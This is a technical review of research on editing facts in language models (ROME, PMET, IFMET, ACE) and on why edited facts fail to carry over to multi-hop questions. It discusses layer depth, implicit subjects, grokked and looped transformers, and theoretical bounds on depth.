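| Before the edit | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Edit with u = (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1.2, 2, 1.2) |
| Edit with u = (1, −0.75) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |

A real layer has far too many keys to protect them all perfectly.

For any key x, a rank-one edit changes the output by the gap times u·x. The edit therefore takes full effect only at tokens whose key in that layer makes u·x close to 1. If a prompt never names Spain, the edit can work only if inferring Spain produces a key in that layer similar to the one the "Spain" token would produce.

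### The edited fact as the first or the second hop

Zhang and colleagues used PMET to edit facts in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They tested the edited model on two sets of two-hop prompts from MQuAKE. In one set, the edited fact is the first hop. For example, if the edit changes Spain's capital to Hartford, "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" should lead to the mayor of Hartford. In the other set, the edited fact is the second hop, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", where the model must first infer Spain.

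| | First hop, question | Second hop, question | First hop, unfinished sentence | Second hop, unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original answers | 50.62% | 41.72% | 20.31% | 18.63% |
| Edited model, new answers | 64.29% | 2.93% | 43.37% | 4.60% |

Before the edit, GPT-J did almost as well on the second set as on the first, so the difficulty of the prompts can't explain the sharp drop afterward. The edited model can exceed the baseline on the first set because the new chain requires a different second fact, which GPT-J may recall more reliably.

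On MQuAKE-3K, a larger set that includes longer chains, they also measured how often the model gave the old answer and the new one. On the 786 questions where the edits fall at the end of the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer 44.27% of the time before the edit and 41.85% after it, and the new answer 7.00% of the time before and 6.52% after. The edits therefore made almost no difference on these questions. When the edits fell at the start of the chain, the share of new answers rose from 6.03% to 12.13%, a much smaller gain than the two-hop sets suggest.

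Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deeper MLP sublayers still hold the old fact, but the results have other possible explanations. GPT-J might infer Spain from "the country where Barcelona" within layers 3 to 8 and look up the capital there, but with a key too different from the one at "Spain" for the edit to take effect. It would then give the old answer without using any deeper store. The edit would also leave any direct association between Barcelona and Madrid unchanged.

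*KELE* proposes that traces of the old single-hop fact remain after an edit and pull the model back to its original answer on multi-hop questions, so its method erases the old knowledge while adding the new. *CaKE* (2025) instead attributes the failure to edits in one or a few layers that don't become part of the model's reasoning pathways. Training the model on a few examples designed to build these pathways improved multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE by 20% on average. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that multi-hop reasoning depends on components beyond those that recall the single fact. These accounts agree that the edited fact doesn't carry over to multi-hop answers, but only Zhang and colleagues explain this mainly by depth.

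### Adding an edit in the deeper layers

If the old fact remains in deeper layers, editing those layers too should help. Zhang and colleagues built a method called IFMET to do this. It first makes the usual PMET edit in layers 3 to 8. It then takes Wikidata facts that lead to the edited subject, such as (Barcelona, country, Spain), and keeps those the model can recall. It turns each one into a two-hop edit prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Finally, it uses these prompts to make a second PMET edit in layers 16 to 20, this time at the last token.

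On MQuAKE-3K, the share of new answers rose from 11.17% with PMET to 23.04% with IFMET. For edits at the end of the chain, it rose from 6.52% to 33.38%, while the share of old answers fell from 41.85% to 24.25%. The paper's headline comparison, 17.04% for PMET against 31.01% for IFMET, comes from prompts that let the model write out its reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about subjects the model must infer.

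Part of the gain could come from practice on the test format. The second edit trains the model to output "Hartford" after two-hop prompts that use the same types of relation as the test questions. Zhang and colleagues don't mention excluding a test question's own first fact from the edit prompts. If the Barcelona prompt appeared in both the edit and the test, a correct answer would show only that the edit had worked on that prompt.

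The ablations are more informative. The second edit differs from the first in its prompt, depth and token position, and in each ablation Zhang and colleagues reversed one of these differences. In the table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one when the prompt names the subject. Specificity is the share of related facts that stay unchanged.

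| GPT-J, one edit at a time | Multi-hop accuracy | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFMET in full | 28.38% | 99.56% | 69.87% |
| Second edit with single-hop prompts | 17.69% | 100.00% | 77.71% |
| Second edit at the last subject token | 18.12% | 88.21% | 78.60% |
| Second edit in shallow layers | 15.07% | 99.56% | 70.31% |
| Second edit only | 23.14% | 66.59% | 62.61% |
| PMET (first edit only) | 15.94% | 88.21% | 78.60% |

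Reversing any one of the three removes most of the gain. The pattern was the same in LLaMA 2 7B, where IFMET scored 28.38%, compared with 15.28% for the version with a shallow second edit and 16.38% for PMET. Disturbing the model alone does not explain the improvement, because the shallow version lowered specificity about as much as full IFMET without improving accuracy.

Depth therefore matters when the second edit uses two-hop prompts at the last token, but the reason could be when the model represents the subject there rather than where it stores the fact. The implicit subject doesn't peak in the logit lens at GPT-J's last token until layers 15 to 17. If layers 3 to 8 don't yet represent Spain at that token, a shallow edit has no key for Spain to use, and it would fail even if the model normally retrieved the capital in those layers at another token.

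Zhang and colleagues did not test a shallow edit with a two-hop prompt at the token "Barcelona", where Biran and colleagues often decoded implicit subjects in early layers. If that edit worked as well as the deep edit at the last token, the advantage of depth would depend on the position. Two kinds of prompt, two depths and two positions make eight possible second edits, and Zhang and colleagues tested four of them. Their results show that the full combination works, but not how much the prompt, depth and position would each contribute in other combinations.

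### Changing only the depth of the edit

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of depth more cleanly. It edits GPT-J with ROME, varying only the layer and always using a single-hop prompt and the last subject token. It then tests the edited model on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, 240 with the edited fact as the first hop and 359 with it as the second. Worked examples before each question encourage GPT-J to answer immediately.

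One of their examples is the question of which country the world's tallest building is in. An edit that replaces the Burj Khalifa with the Eiffel Tower as the tallest building changes the first hop, and the model should then answer France. An edit that changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain changes the second hop, and the model should answer Spain.

| Edited layers (of 28) | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Accuracy on the edited second fact alone, rephrased |
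|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% |

Early edits work better for the first hop and late edits for the second, as expected from the scheduling argument of Biran and colleagues. Accuracy rises with later edits to the second hop even though late edits otherwise work less well. After edits at layer 20, GPT-J gave the new fact for only 28.1% of rephrased single-hop questions. Two-hop accuracy was about a twentieth of the accuracy on these questions for edits at layer 5, and more than a third for edits at layer 20.

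He and colleagues attribute the decline on rephrased questions to changes in the subject's key. Across 500 cases, they compared the key in the original edit prompt with the key in a rephrased version. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. In the unprotected version of the Spain example, a key of the same length with a similarity of 0.5 would receive only half the intended change.

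The direction of the depth effect is clear, but the effect is small. The rates of 3.9% and 10.0% correspond to about 14 and 36 correct answers out of 359 questions. The edit at layer 20 uses a key recorded at the words "Burj Khalifa", yet it sometimes works when the question only describes the building. This suggests that GPT-J can produce a similar key in that layer when it infers the Burj Khalifa from a description. It doesn't show that GPT-J found the original answer, the United Arab Emirates, in layer 20 before the edit.

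He and colleagues then put copies of the same fact into several layers, which they call Redundant Editing. With six copies, average accuracy over the two sets of questions rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% for an edit at layer 5. They attribute the gain partly to the model having more layers where it can find the fact in the right order. With copies only in layers 5 and 20, accuracy on the second hop was 6.4%, lower than with layer 20 alone. Those two copies should have served both hops if order were the only obstacle. He and colleagues say more copies are necessary because copies in late layers generalize poorly.

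The second-hop gain could also come from the model giving the new object, such as "Spain", too readily, because that object is the right answer when the edited fact is the second hop. On 100 facts from CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3% for an edit at layer 5 to 17.0% with six copies. With six copies, GPT-J usually preferred the new object even in prompts about similar, unedited subjects. The 39.8% is therefore poor evidence that the model combined two facts. Specificity was also lower for an edit at layer 20, at 65.6%, so the same problem may account for some of the rise between single layers.

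When the edited fact is the first hop, a model that gives the new object too readily becomes less accurate instead. With six copies, the model gave the first-hop answer, such as "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France", in 55.8% of the cases it would otherwise have answered correctly, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that such side effects are a general problem. In their theoretical analysis, a local edit can spread along fragile directions in a model's vectors and eventually cause its reasoning to collapse.

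*KELE* also reports some support for the explanation. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after the edit. The paper infers that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the old knowledge in place.

### Editing query and value neurons

*ACE*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, chooses layers by scoring the neurons inside them. A value neuron is one that directly promotes the answer. If h is the vector before the neuron adds its output n, and w is the answer, its score is

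I(n) = log p(w | h + n) − log p(w | h)

A query neuron's output activates value neurons, though the query neuron may not contribute directly to the answer. Its score is the dot product of its output and a value neuron's input weights, which measures how strongly it can activate that value neuron.

In GPT-J, query neurons usually became active one or two layers before value neurons. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring query neurons in layer 16 lowered performance on two-hop questions by 46.2%, and doing the same in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. This is causal evidence that neurons in the upper middle of GPT-J matter for two-hop questions. But *ACE* doesn't repeat the test on matching questions that name the subject, so it can't show that these neurons are specific to implicit subjects.

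The scores for single-hop questions suggest that deep MLP sublayers promote the answer even when the prompt names the subject. For questions about capitals, the highest-scoring sublayers at GPT-J's last token were 27 and 26, followed by 7, 10 and 12. For questions about nationality, they were 20, 24 and 16. As with the "John" neuron of Shone and Dunlap, though, a high score doesn't show that a neuron stores the fact.

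ACE uses PMET to edit the most important value layers, then the most important query layers. The percentages below are multi-hop accuracy on the MQuAKE-3K questions that the unedited models could answer.

| | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 37.01% | 20.78% |
| ACE | 46.45% | 58.24% |
| ACE without the top three query layers | 38.78% | 45.26% |
| ACE without the top two value layers | 33.97% | 34.68% |

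Both kinds of layer contribute, but the value layers contribute more. The number of edited layers doesn't explain the gain, since PMET reached only 38.29% in GPT-J when it edited nine layers, as many as ACE did.

ACE's advantage also depends on the number of edited facts and the method it is compared with. For questions with a single edited fact, ACE scored 45.26% in GPT-J, below PMET's 49.26% and MEMIT's 64.30%, so its higher average there comes from chains with several edits. In Qwen3-8B, the newer method AlphaEdit, which restricts the update to directions that leave preserved knowledge unchanged, reached 45.59%, more than twice PMET's score. The main tests also included worked examples with written reasoning, so they only weakly test recall from implicit subjects.

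*ACE* gives inconsistent layer numbers for GPT-J, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about depth. Its analysis puts the query layers at 16 to 18 and the value layers at 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. Its experimental settings list layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. If the settings are correct, ACE edits the same shallow layers as PMET plus the last three layers of the network. IFMET improved accuracy with a second edit in layers 16 to 20, so the two methods together don't identify one deep location for the fact.

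### Whether an edit can show where a fact was

All of these experiments face an objection from Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing results are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They applied ROME to nine different layers of GPT-J and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the other layers they tested except the last. Tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them. Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13.

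Hase and colleagues considered whether inserting a false fact was the wrong test. Knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for erasing or strengthening it, so they tried both. They also tried making the model give the correct answer when noise hid the subject, which is the task closest to causal tracing. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success after accounting for the choice of layer.

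A successful edit in layers 16 to 20 is weak evidence that the original fact about Spain's capital was stored there, because the new weights may override whatever the model has already retrieved. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion about edits to internal vectors. It searches for the best edit at a given location and describes a case where the evidence from editing looks strong although the behaviour is not localized there.

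Hase and colleagues think tracing still shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights has the most effect. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. They add that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and swapping layers usually damages the model badly.

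Hochman and colleagues propose that several layers must process a subject's tokens before the model can recall a fact about it, so an edit may succeed by changing one necessary step even if the knowledge isn't stored there. In their Angela Merkel example, an edit to layer 4 could change the answer by changing what layer 8 receives, without layer 4 containing the fact.

This would explain why many early layers are suitable for editing, but Hochman and colleagues made no edits to test the explanation. It also doesn't easily explain why ROME works at layer 25 of GPT-J. In the models Hochman and colleagues studied, the subject's own tokens usually needed no more processing after the first quarter of the network. A late edit would then have to override the stored fact or act on one of the redundant deeper paths, which the model may not use in a normal run.

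Another possible reply is that the objection concerns single-hop edits, which succeed at almost every layer and so leave tracing little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues partly answer this. They repeated the analysis with rephrased prompts and with facts about similar subjects, and they got the same result. But two-hop accuracy varies considerably with the depth of the edit. A similar analysis could test whether the layer where a question's implicit subject becomes readable predicts the best layer to edit for that question. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report such an analysis.

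If models had separate stores for named and implicit subjects, editing the shallow store should change answers to prompts that name the subject, and editing the deep store should change answers to prompts that imply it. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit the first prediction, since PMET's shallow edits had an efficacy of 88.21% on named subjects but barely affected facts at the end of a chain. They fit the second less well, because when the researchers made only the deep edit, using two-hop prompts alone, GPT-J still preferred the new answer for 66.59% of the prompts that named the subject. The weights in layers 16 to 20 can therefore influence both kinds of recall.

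## Models trained on controlled sets of facts

Researchers can rarely tell whether the training text of a pretrained model such as GPT-J presented a fact on its own, as a step towards another fact, or together with the final answer. This makes it hard to check whether the model stores a second copy of a fact in its deeper layers, or what would lead it to do so. If researchers instead train a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, they know every fact in the training data and the role each one played, and they can test the model on two-hop questions whose answers were not in that data.

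### Two-hop recall that develops after memorization

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation is a single token. With real entities, a single-hop prompt would be "Picasso citizenship" (answer "Spain"), and a two-hop prompt would be "Picasso citizenship capital" (answer "Madrid").

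The training data included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. It also included two-hop examples, which Wang and colleagues built from only 95% of the facts, here called the combined facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. One of the main runs used 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for every combined fact.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about combined facts. When training continued for around 50 times as long, accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. On two-hop questions that chain two isolated facts, the model showed no sign of success even after two million steps.

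How quickly the model generalized depended on the number of two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no difference. Larger models needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

Nobody has measured this ratio for ordinary web text, but it probably varies a lot between relations. If so, a pretrained model could have learned to chain some kinds of facts and not others. That would fit the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, in which models succeeded far more often when the implicit subject was a country than a year.

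### A second copy in the upper layers

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching on 300 of the two-hop training examples to find out how the trained model answers. For the patching, they ran the model again with one input token swapped for another of the same type, and counted how often copying a single vector from that run into the original run changed the answer.

By layer 5 of 8, the vector at "citizenship" encodes Spain, while the vector at "capital" still encodes only the relation and isn't affected by changing "Picasso" or "citizenship". The layers above combine the two vectors to produce "Madrid". The model therefore recalls Picasso's citizenship in the lower layers and Spain's capital in the upper ones, as the hop-by-hop account predicts.

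Before the model could generalize, a lens could already decode the implicit subject, "Spain", from layer 5, but that vector had very little effect on the answer. "Spain" was decodable because "Picasso citizenship" is itself a single-hop prompt, and the model computes the same vector there whether or not another relation follows. At this stage, the model had probably memorized each two-hop answer directly. The vector's effect on the final prediction grew during the long second phase of training.

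Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of storage each solution needs. Memorizing everything in the run described above takes 313,600 entries, one for each fact and each two-hop example. The two-step solution needs at most 80,000, because it stores all the facts once in the lower layers and stores only those that serve as a second hop again in the upper layers. Weight decay, a part of training that penalizes large weights, favours the solution that needs less storage. Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the model generalize earlier, which fits this explanation.

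The same explanation accounts for the failure on isolated facts. If a fact never occurs as a second hop in training, the model isn't rewarded for storing it in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 encodes the correct implicit subject and second relation for these questions too, so the model completes the first lookup and fails at the second.

A useful control is a task in which the model had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people is older. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieved both values in its first five layers, each at the entity's own token, and compared them in later layers. Unlike in the previous task, it also generalized to isolated facts. So the model can recall two facts in one run. It has difficulty when it needs one fact to look up the other, because the second lookup then has to happen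 in layers that may not contain the fact.

This is the best available model of the shallow and deep copies that Zhang and colleagues claim for GPT-J, but the analogy has limits. The upper layers of the small model contain only facts that training used as second hops, so a model with this structure would not store every fact twice. Wang and colleagues also infer the second copy from the model's behaviour and the order of its computation, not from erasing one copy and showing that the other survived. And a pretrained model has many more layers, in which Hochman and colleagues found several overlapping ways to process the same subject.

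### Which of the two hops fails

Wang and colleagues tested chains of two isolated facts, so their accuracy figures alone don't show which hop fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the experiment with the same kind of data and model, and adds chains that pair an isolated fact with a combined one. The model learned to answer when only the first fact was isolated, though later in training than for two combined facts. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance, whether the first was isolated or combined.

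The implicit subject again appeared by layer 5. To test whether the model represents Spain the same way whichever fact leads to it, the researchers replaced the layer-5 vector for Spain with one from a different single-hop prompt, such as "Barcelona country". Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later the model still answered correctly, first with vectors from combined facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. Each change coincided with better accuracy on the corresponding questions. A shared representation of Spain therefore seems to let the model answer questions with a new first fact, although the evidence is mostly that the representation and the ability developed at the same time.

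The paper attributes the failure of the second hop to how the model processes single-hop prompts during training. Given "Spain capital", the lower layers find Madrid and the upper layers only turn it into an output, so the upper layers are never trained to find Madrid from Spain. As evidence, the paper shows that a linear map closely reproduces the computation between layer 5 and the output on single-hop prompts, but not on two-hop prompts. This fits the explanation, though it mainly confirms that two-hop prompts require more computation in the upper layers.

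A further training experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained only layer 5 and the layers above it on the isolated facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal vectors, one for the subject and one for the relation, instead of the usual tokens. Accuracy on the chains that had failed improved substantially, even though this training included no two-hop examples. In effect, the training adds the missing second copy, which the model can then use.

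These results help explain two findings by Balesni and colleagues in pretrained models. The first is that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented first fact with a real second one, such as who created Scala, but could not combine two invented facts. The small model shows the same asymmetry. A real fact may have served as a second hop many times during pretraining, while an invented fact that appears only by itself in fine-tuning has not. The second finding is that training the second facts into layers 12 to 24 did not help the model combine facts. The training input named each subject, so those layers may have learned to retrieve the facts from a named subject but not from an inferred one. If so, the model has to store a fact in a suitable layer and also be able to retrieve it from the form an inferred subject takes in that layer.

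### Examples that link a name's two roles

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove a result about this format problem for a much simpler model. Its training data contains first facts (a leads to b by relation r₁) and second facts (b leads to c by relation r₂). In one version, the data also contains examples in which b leads to b, which they call identity bridges. This is like adding "Spain is Spain" to the training text.

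In their setting, the model answers every two-hop question correctly if it trains with the identity bridges. Without them, it learns all the single facts but does no better than guessing on these questions, because of the format mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected. The first facts teach the model to produce "Spain" from Picasso's vector, and the identity bridges teach it to do the same from Spain's own vector. Training therefore makes the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so whatever the model learns about Spain's capital also applies to Picasso.

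The proof assumes a single attention layer followed by a linear layer, input vectors at right angles to one another, and training that fits the attention layer first. It also assumes that the first facts and identity bridges appear often enough. But a GPT-2 model with ordinary training behaved the same way. It answered 99.7% of the two-hop questions correctly with identity bridges and 0% without them, and the similarity between the vectors for a and b was 0.96 with bridges and 0.02 without.

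The task that Xu and colleagues call two-hop reasoning is also simpler than the Picasso prompt. Their test question gives only the starting entity *a* and the second relation, as in "Picasso capital", because each *a* has just one first fact. The model can answer by treating Picasso as if he were Spain. That wouldn't work for a real person, who also has a mother, a birthplace and a profession, because one vector can't resemble all of them at once. The method also involves only one lookup, so it provides no evidence about the layers in which successive lookups take place.

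Xu and colleagues tested pretrained models of up to eight billion parameters on analogies, where two things share one property and the model must transfer another. Those tests don't show that identity bridges matter for two-hop recall in such models. Ordinary text plausibly supplies something similar, because a passage about Spain usually repeats the name. "Spain" is then often both an input and the next word to predict. Invented names that appear in only a few fine-tuning sentences would fill both roles much less often.

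### Using the same layers twice

If the second hop fails because the upper layers lack certain facts, giving the upper and lower layers the same weights should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by making layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4. The model then learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than combined ones.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* builds a looped transformer using the same division into two groups of four layers. The table compares the standard model with looped models, including one trained on Wikidata facts written as natural language.

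| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

These figures are for a GPT-type architecture. With a Llama-type one, the figures in the last two rows fell to 83% and 54% for invented facts and to 74% and 62% for Wikidata facts. Looping therefore removes most, but not all, of the problem.

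Looping also made the vector for an inferred subject more like the vector for a named one. In the standard model, the vector for an inferred Spain after layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the vector for a named Spain after layer 1. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Sharing weights both makes the facts available again and pushes the two vectors towards one format, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributes.

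In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains in a released model that runs the same four layers six times. The prompt gives a starting entity and up to a dozen or so relations, and the model has to supply every fact from its weights. Linear probes decoded the implicit subjects in the order of the chain, with later subjects appearing in later loops.

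They then tested on ten-hop chains whether the model uses what the probes decode. At the furthest point the model had reached in the chain, they replaced part of one vector h with the corresponding part from a donor prompt:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

P keeps only the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart, so the rest of the vector stays the same. The donor prompt starts from a different entity but has the same remaining relations. After replacements in loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer that follows from the donor's entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Changes of the same size in random directions produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often.

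Two further results support the view that the model continues the chain from the new entity. After replacements in loops 1 to 4, the new answer almost never appeared before loop 5, so the donor vector had not simply supplied the finished answer. And when the donor had reached the same entity through a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. These tests are much stronger than decoding alone, and they show that the model can use one set of weights for many successive hops. But different layers within the four-layer block may still hold copies of the same facts, because a single loop often carried the effect of a replacement two entities further along the chain.

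Massoli and colleagues also measured when facts about named subjects become readable. They trained looped models with 11 shared layers on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people and read the vectors with a trained lens at the positions where the model predicts each attribute. In models with four loops, the information reached 95% of its final level after 2.0 loops for 20,000 people, 3.0 for 50,000 and 3.8 for 100,000. Models with eight loops took nearly twice as many loops for the same number of people. Because every loop runs the same weights, the delay can't mean that the facts are stored deeper.

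The delay also disappeared when training rewarded the right answer after every loop and gave each loop its own output step. In all eight configurations tested, nearly all the information was then readable after the first loop. So the depth at which a lens finds a fact depends on both where the fact is and how the model was trained. This applies to ordinary models too. In comparable models without loops, half the final information was readable only after 65% to 92% of the layers, even though the prompts named their subjects.

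How much of this applies to current language models depends on their architecture. GPT-J and the Llama and Qwen models in the earlier experiments have separate weights in every layer, so they can't reuse a store of facts in this way within a single run. For them, the looped models are mainly evidence about the cause of the failure, because most of the failure disappears when later layers have access to the same facts in the same format.

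### The cost of longer chains

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* extends the chains to three and four facts. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people, each with 20 relations, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They increased the number of training questions until the model could answer new ones. The table shows the smallest number they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy, next to the number of questions the data allows.

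| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions required by ten. With half the required number, the model scored 4.9% on three-hop questions and 6.3% on four-hop ones. The researchers describe this growth as exponential, but they tested only three chain lengths and widely spaced training sizes. With a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, the requirement grew more slowly, by a factor of five and then four.

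The number of possible relation sequences seems to be the main cause. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The order of training also matters. A model trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop needed only 100,000 four-hop questions in addition to the easier ones. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less.

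The model that had learned four-hop questions looked up the facts in sequence across its layers. In these prompts the person's name comes near the end, and probes found all the implicit subjects at the last token. Patching showed that the first implicit subject mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers. A model can therefore infer a subject and begin to use it at the last token in its lowest layers.

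The structure of the data limits what this result shows about storage. The researchers arranged the people in five tiers, with each relation leading to the next tier, and every question starts in the bottom tier. Each fact can therefore appear in the questions at only one hop, so the model never has to use the same fact at two different hops. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, having to do so produced a second copy of the fact.

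### Why longer chains need more layers

The paper also gives a proof that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops. The proof treats the prompt as a message between two parties. One holds the relations, and the other holds the person's name and the few tokens after it. Nothing computed at the relation tokens can depend on the name, which comes later, so the second party can learn about the relations only through attention.

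Suppose the model has L layers with H attention heads each, and vectors of d numbers stored with p bits each. The proof counts four tokens from the name onwards. At each of them, every head in every layer delivers one vector from the earlier tokens, which makes at most 4LHpd bits. These bits must be enough to distinguish every different function that k relations can form when applied in sequence. For some sets of relations, there are at least 2^(k/2) such functions, so 4LHpd must be at least k/2, or

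L ≥ k / (8pdH)

This result holds only if attention patterns don't depend on the person named in the question. The researchers consider that a reasonable special case because they see no obvious way such dependence would help. The proof also concerns the worst case, and some sets of relations allow shortcuts that need few layers.

The bound is extremely weak for real models. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the bound for chains of up to a million relations. The proof therefore can't explain why a 12-layer model uses successive layers for a chain of four. The evidence that it does comes from the patching experiment, which examined one trained model and doesn't show that every transformer must work this way.

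The data requirement may carry over more readily. The researchers report that it persisted in pretrained GPT-2 and in versions with up to 770 million parameters. Few texts require a reader to work out the fourth fact in a chain, and even fewer do so for many different sequences of relations. This scarcity could contribute to the steep fall in accuracy that Detkov and colleagues found for longer chains in much larger models. Some recent models do better, but nobody outside the companies that built them knows how many such examples were in their training data.

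### Storing facts in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a model in which most of the information is already in the subject's input vector, whereas the accounts above all assume that a layer looks up the fact. With N subjects and R relations, each subject's vector consists of R blocks, and each block contains a code for one attribute. Spain's vector, for example, would have one block for Madrid, one for the euro and so on. A small MLP uses the relation in the prompt to select which block to keep. The paper proves that one layer is enough for this, with vectors of 6R log N + 1 entries and an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N.

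In an earlier theory, the input vectors are random and fixed, so the attention and MLP weights have to store all N × R facts, and the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of facts. With learned vectors, doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length of each vector. The model then needs fewer attention and MLP weights, but its total number of parameters is about the same because the table of input vectors now has to hold the facts.

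Training finds solutions of this kind. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer transformer with learned vectors memorized every fact using 128 entries per vector, while one with fixed random vectors needed 512. In a more direct test, the researchers froze a trained model, invented new facts, and changed only the subjects' vectors to encode them. The model gave many of the new answers without further training. Its MLP had therefore learned to select an attribute rather than memorize particular facts. In such a model, editing the MLP to change one fact would be a poor test of where that fact is stored.

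Two-hop prompts remove most of this advantage, because Picasso's vector would need a block for every pair of relations, such as the capital of his country. With 20 relations, that is 400 blocks for two hops and 8,000 for three. The paper's alternative is a transformer with one layer per hop, where each layer's MLP contains a table of all the facts. Layer 1 maps Picasso to Spain, and layer 2 maps Spain to Madrid.

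This second design stores a complete copy of the facts in each layer, much like the duplicate storage that Wang and colleagues inferred. But the theory doesn't prove the copies are necessary. When the vectors are short, the paper's lower bound on the size of the attention and MLP weights is roughly the size of one full set of facts, however many hops there are. A looped model that reuses a single table several times would be consistent with that bound.

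The researchers looked for a similar structure in five pretrained models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict a subject's attributes from the vector at its last token. For people, the probes scored 0.44 on the input vectors and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. The best layer was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the model. The input vectors therefore already contain some information about a subject, but the layers add much of what the probes detect, as in the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues described. These results are observational, so they don't show that pretrained models store most of their facts in the input vectors or select attributes the way the small model does.

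### Two-hop questions after pretraining on web text

*Physics of Language Models* controls the training of much larger models, but not the individual facts in their training data. It compares 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Some are transformers, and others use designs without ordinary attention.

The prompt in the two-hop test contains all the necessary facts. It lists the birth years of three people, followed by statements that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of". If the prompt includes the fact that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, Ann is the implicit subject. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

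Nearly all the models stayed within five points of that figure. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models almost never failed when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text.

These models seem not to have learned to take the two steps in sequence. Storage in the wrong layers can't explain their failure, because they have nothing to recall from their weights. So when a small pretrained model fails on a two-hop prompt about real facts, that failure alone is weak evidence that the second fact is missing from the deeper layers.

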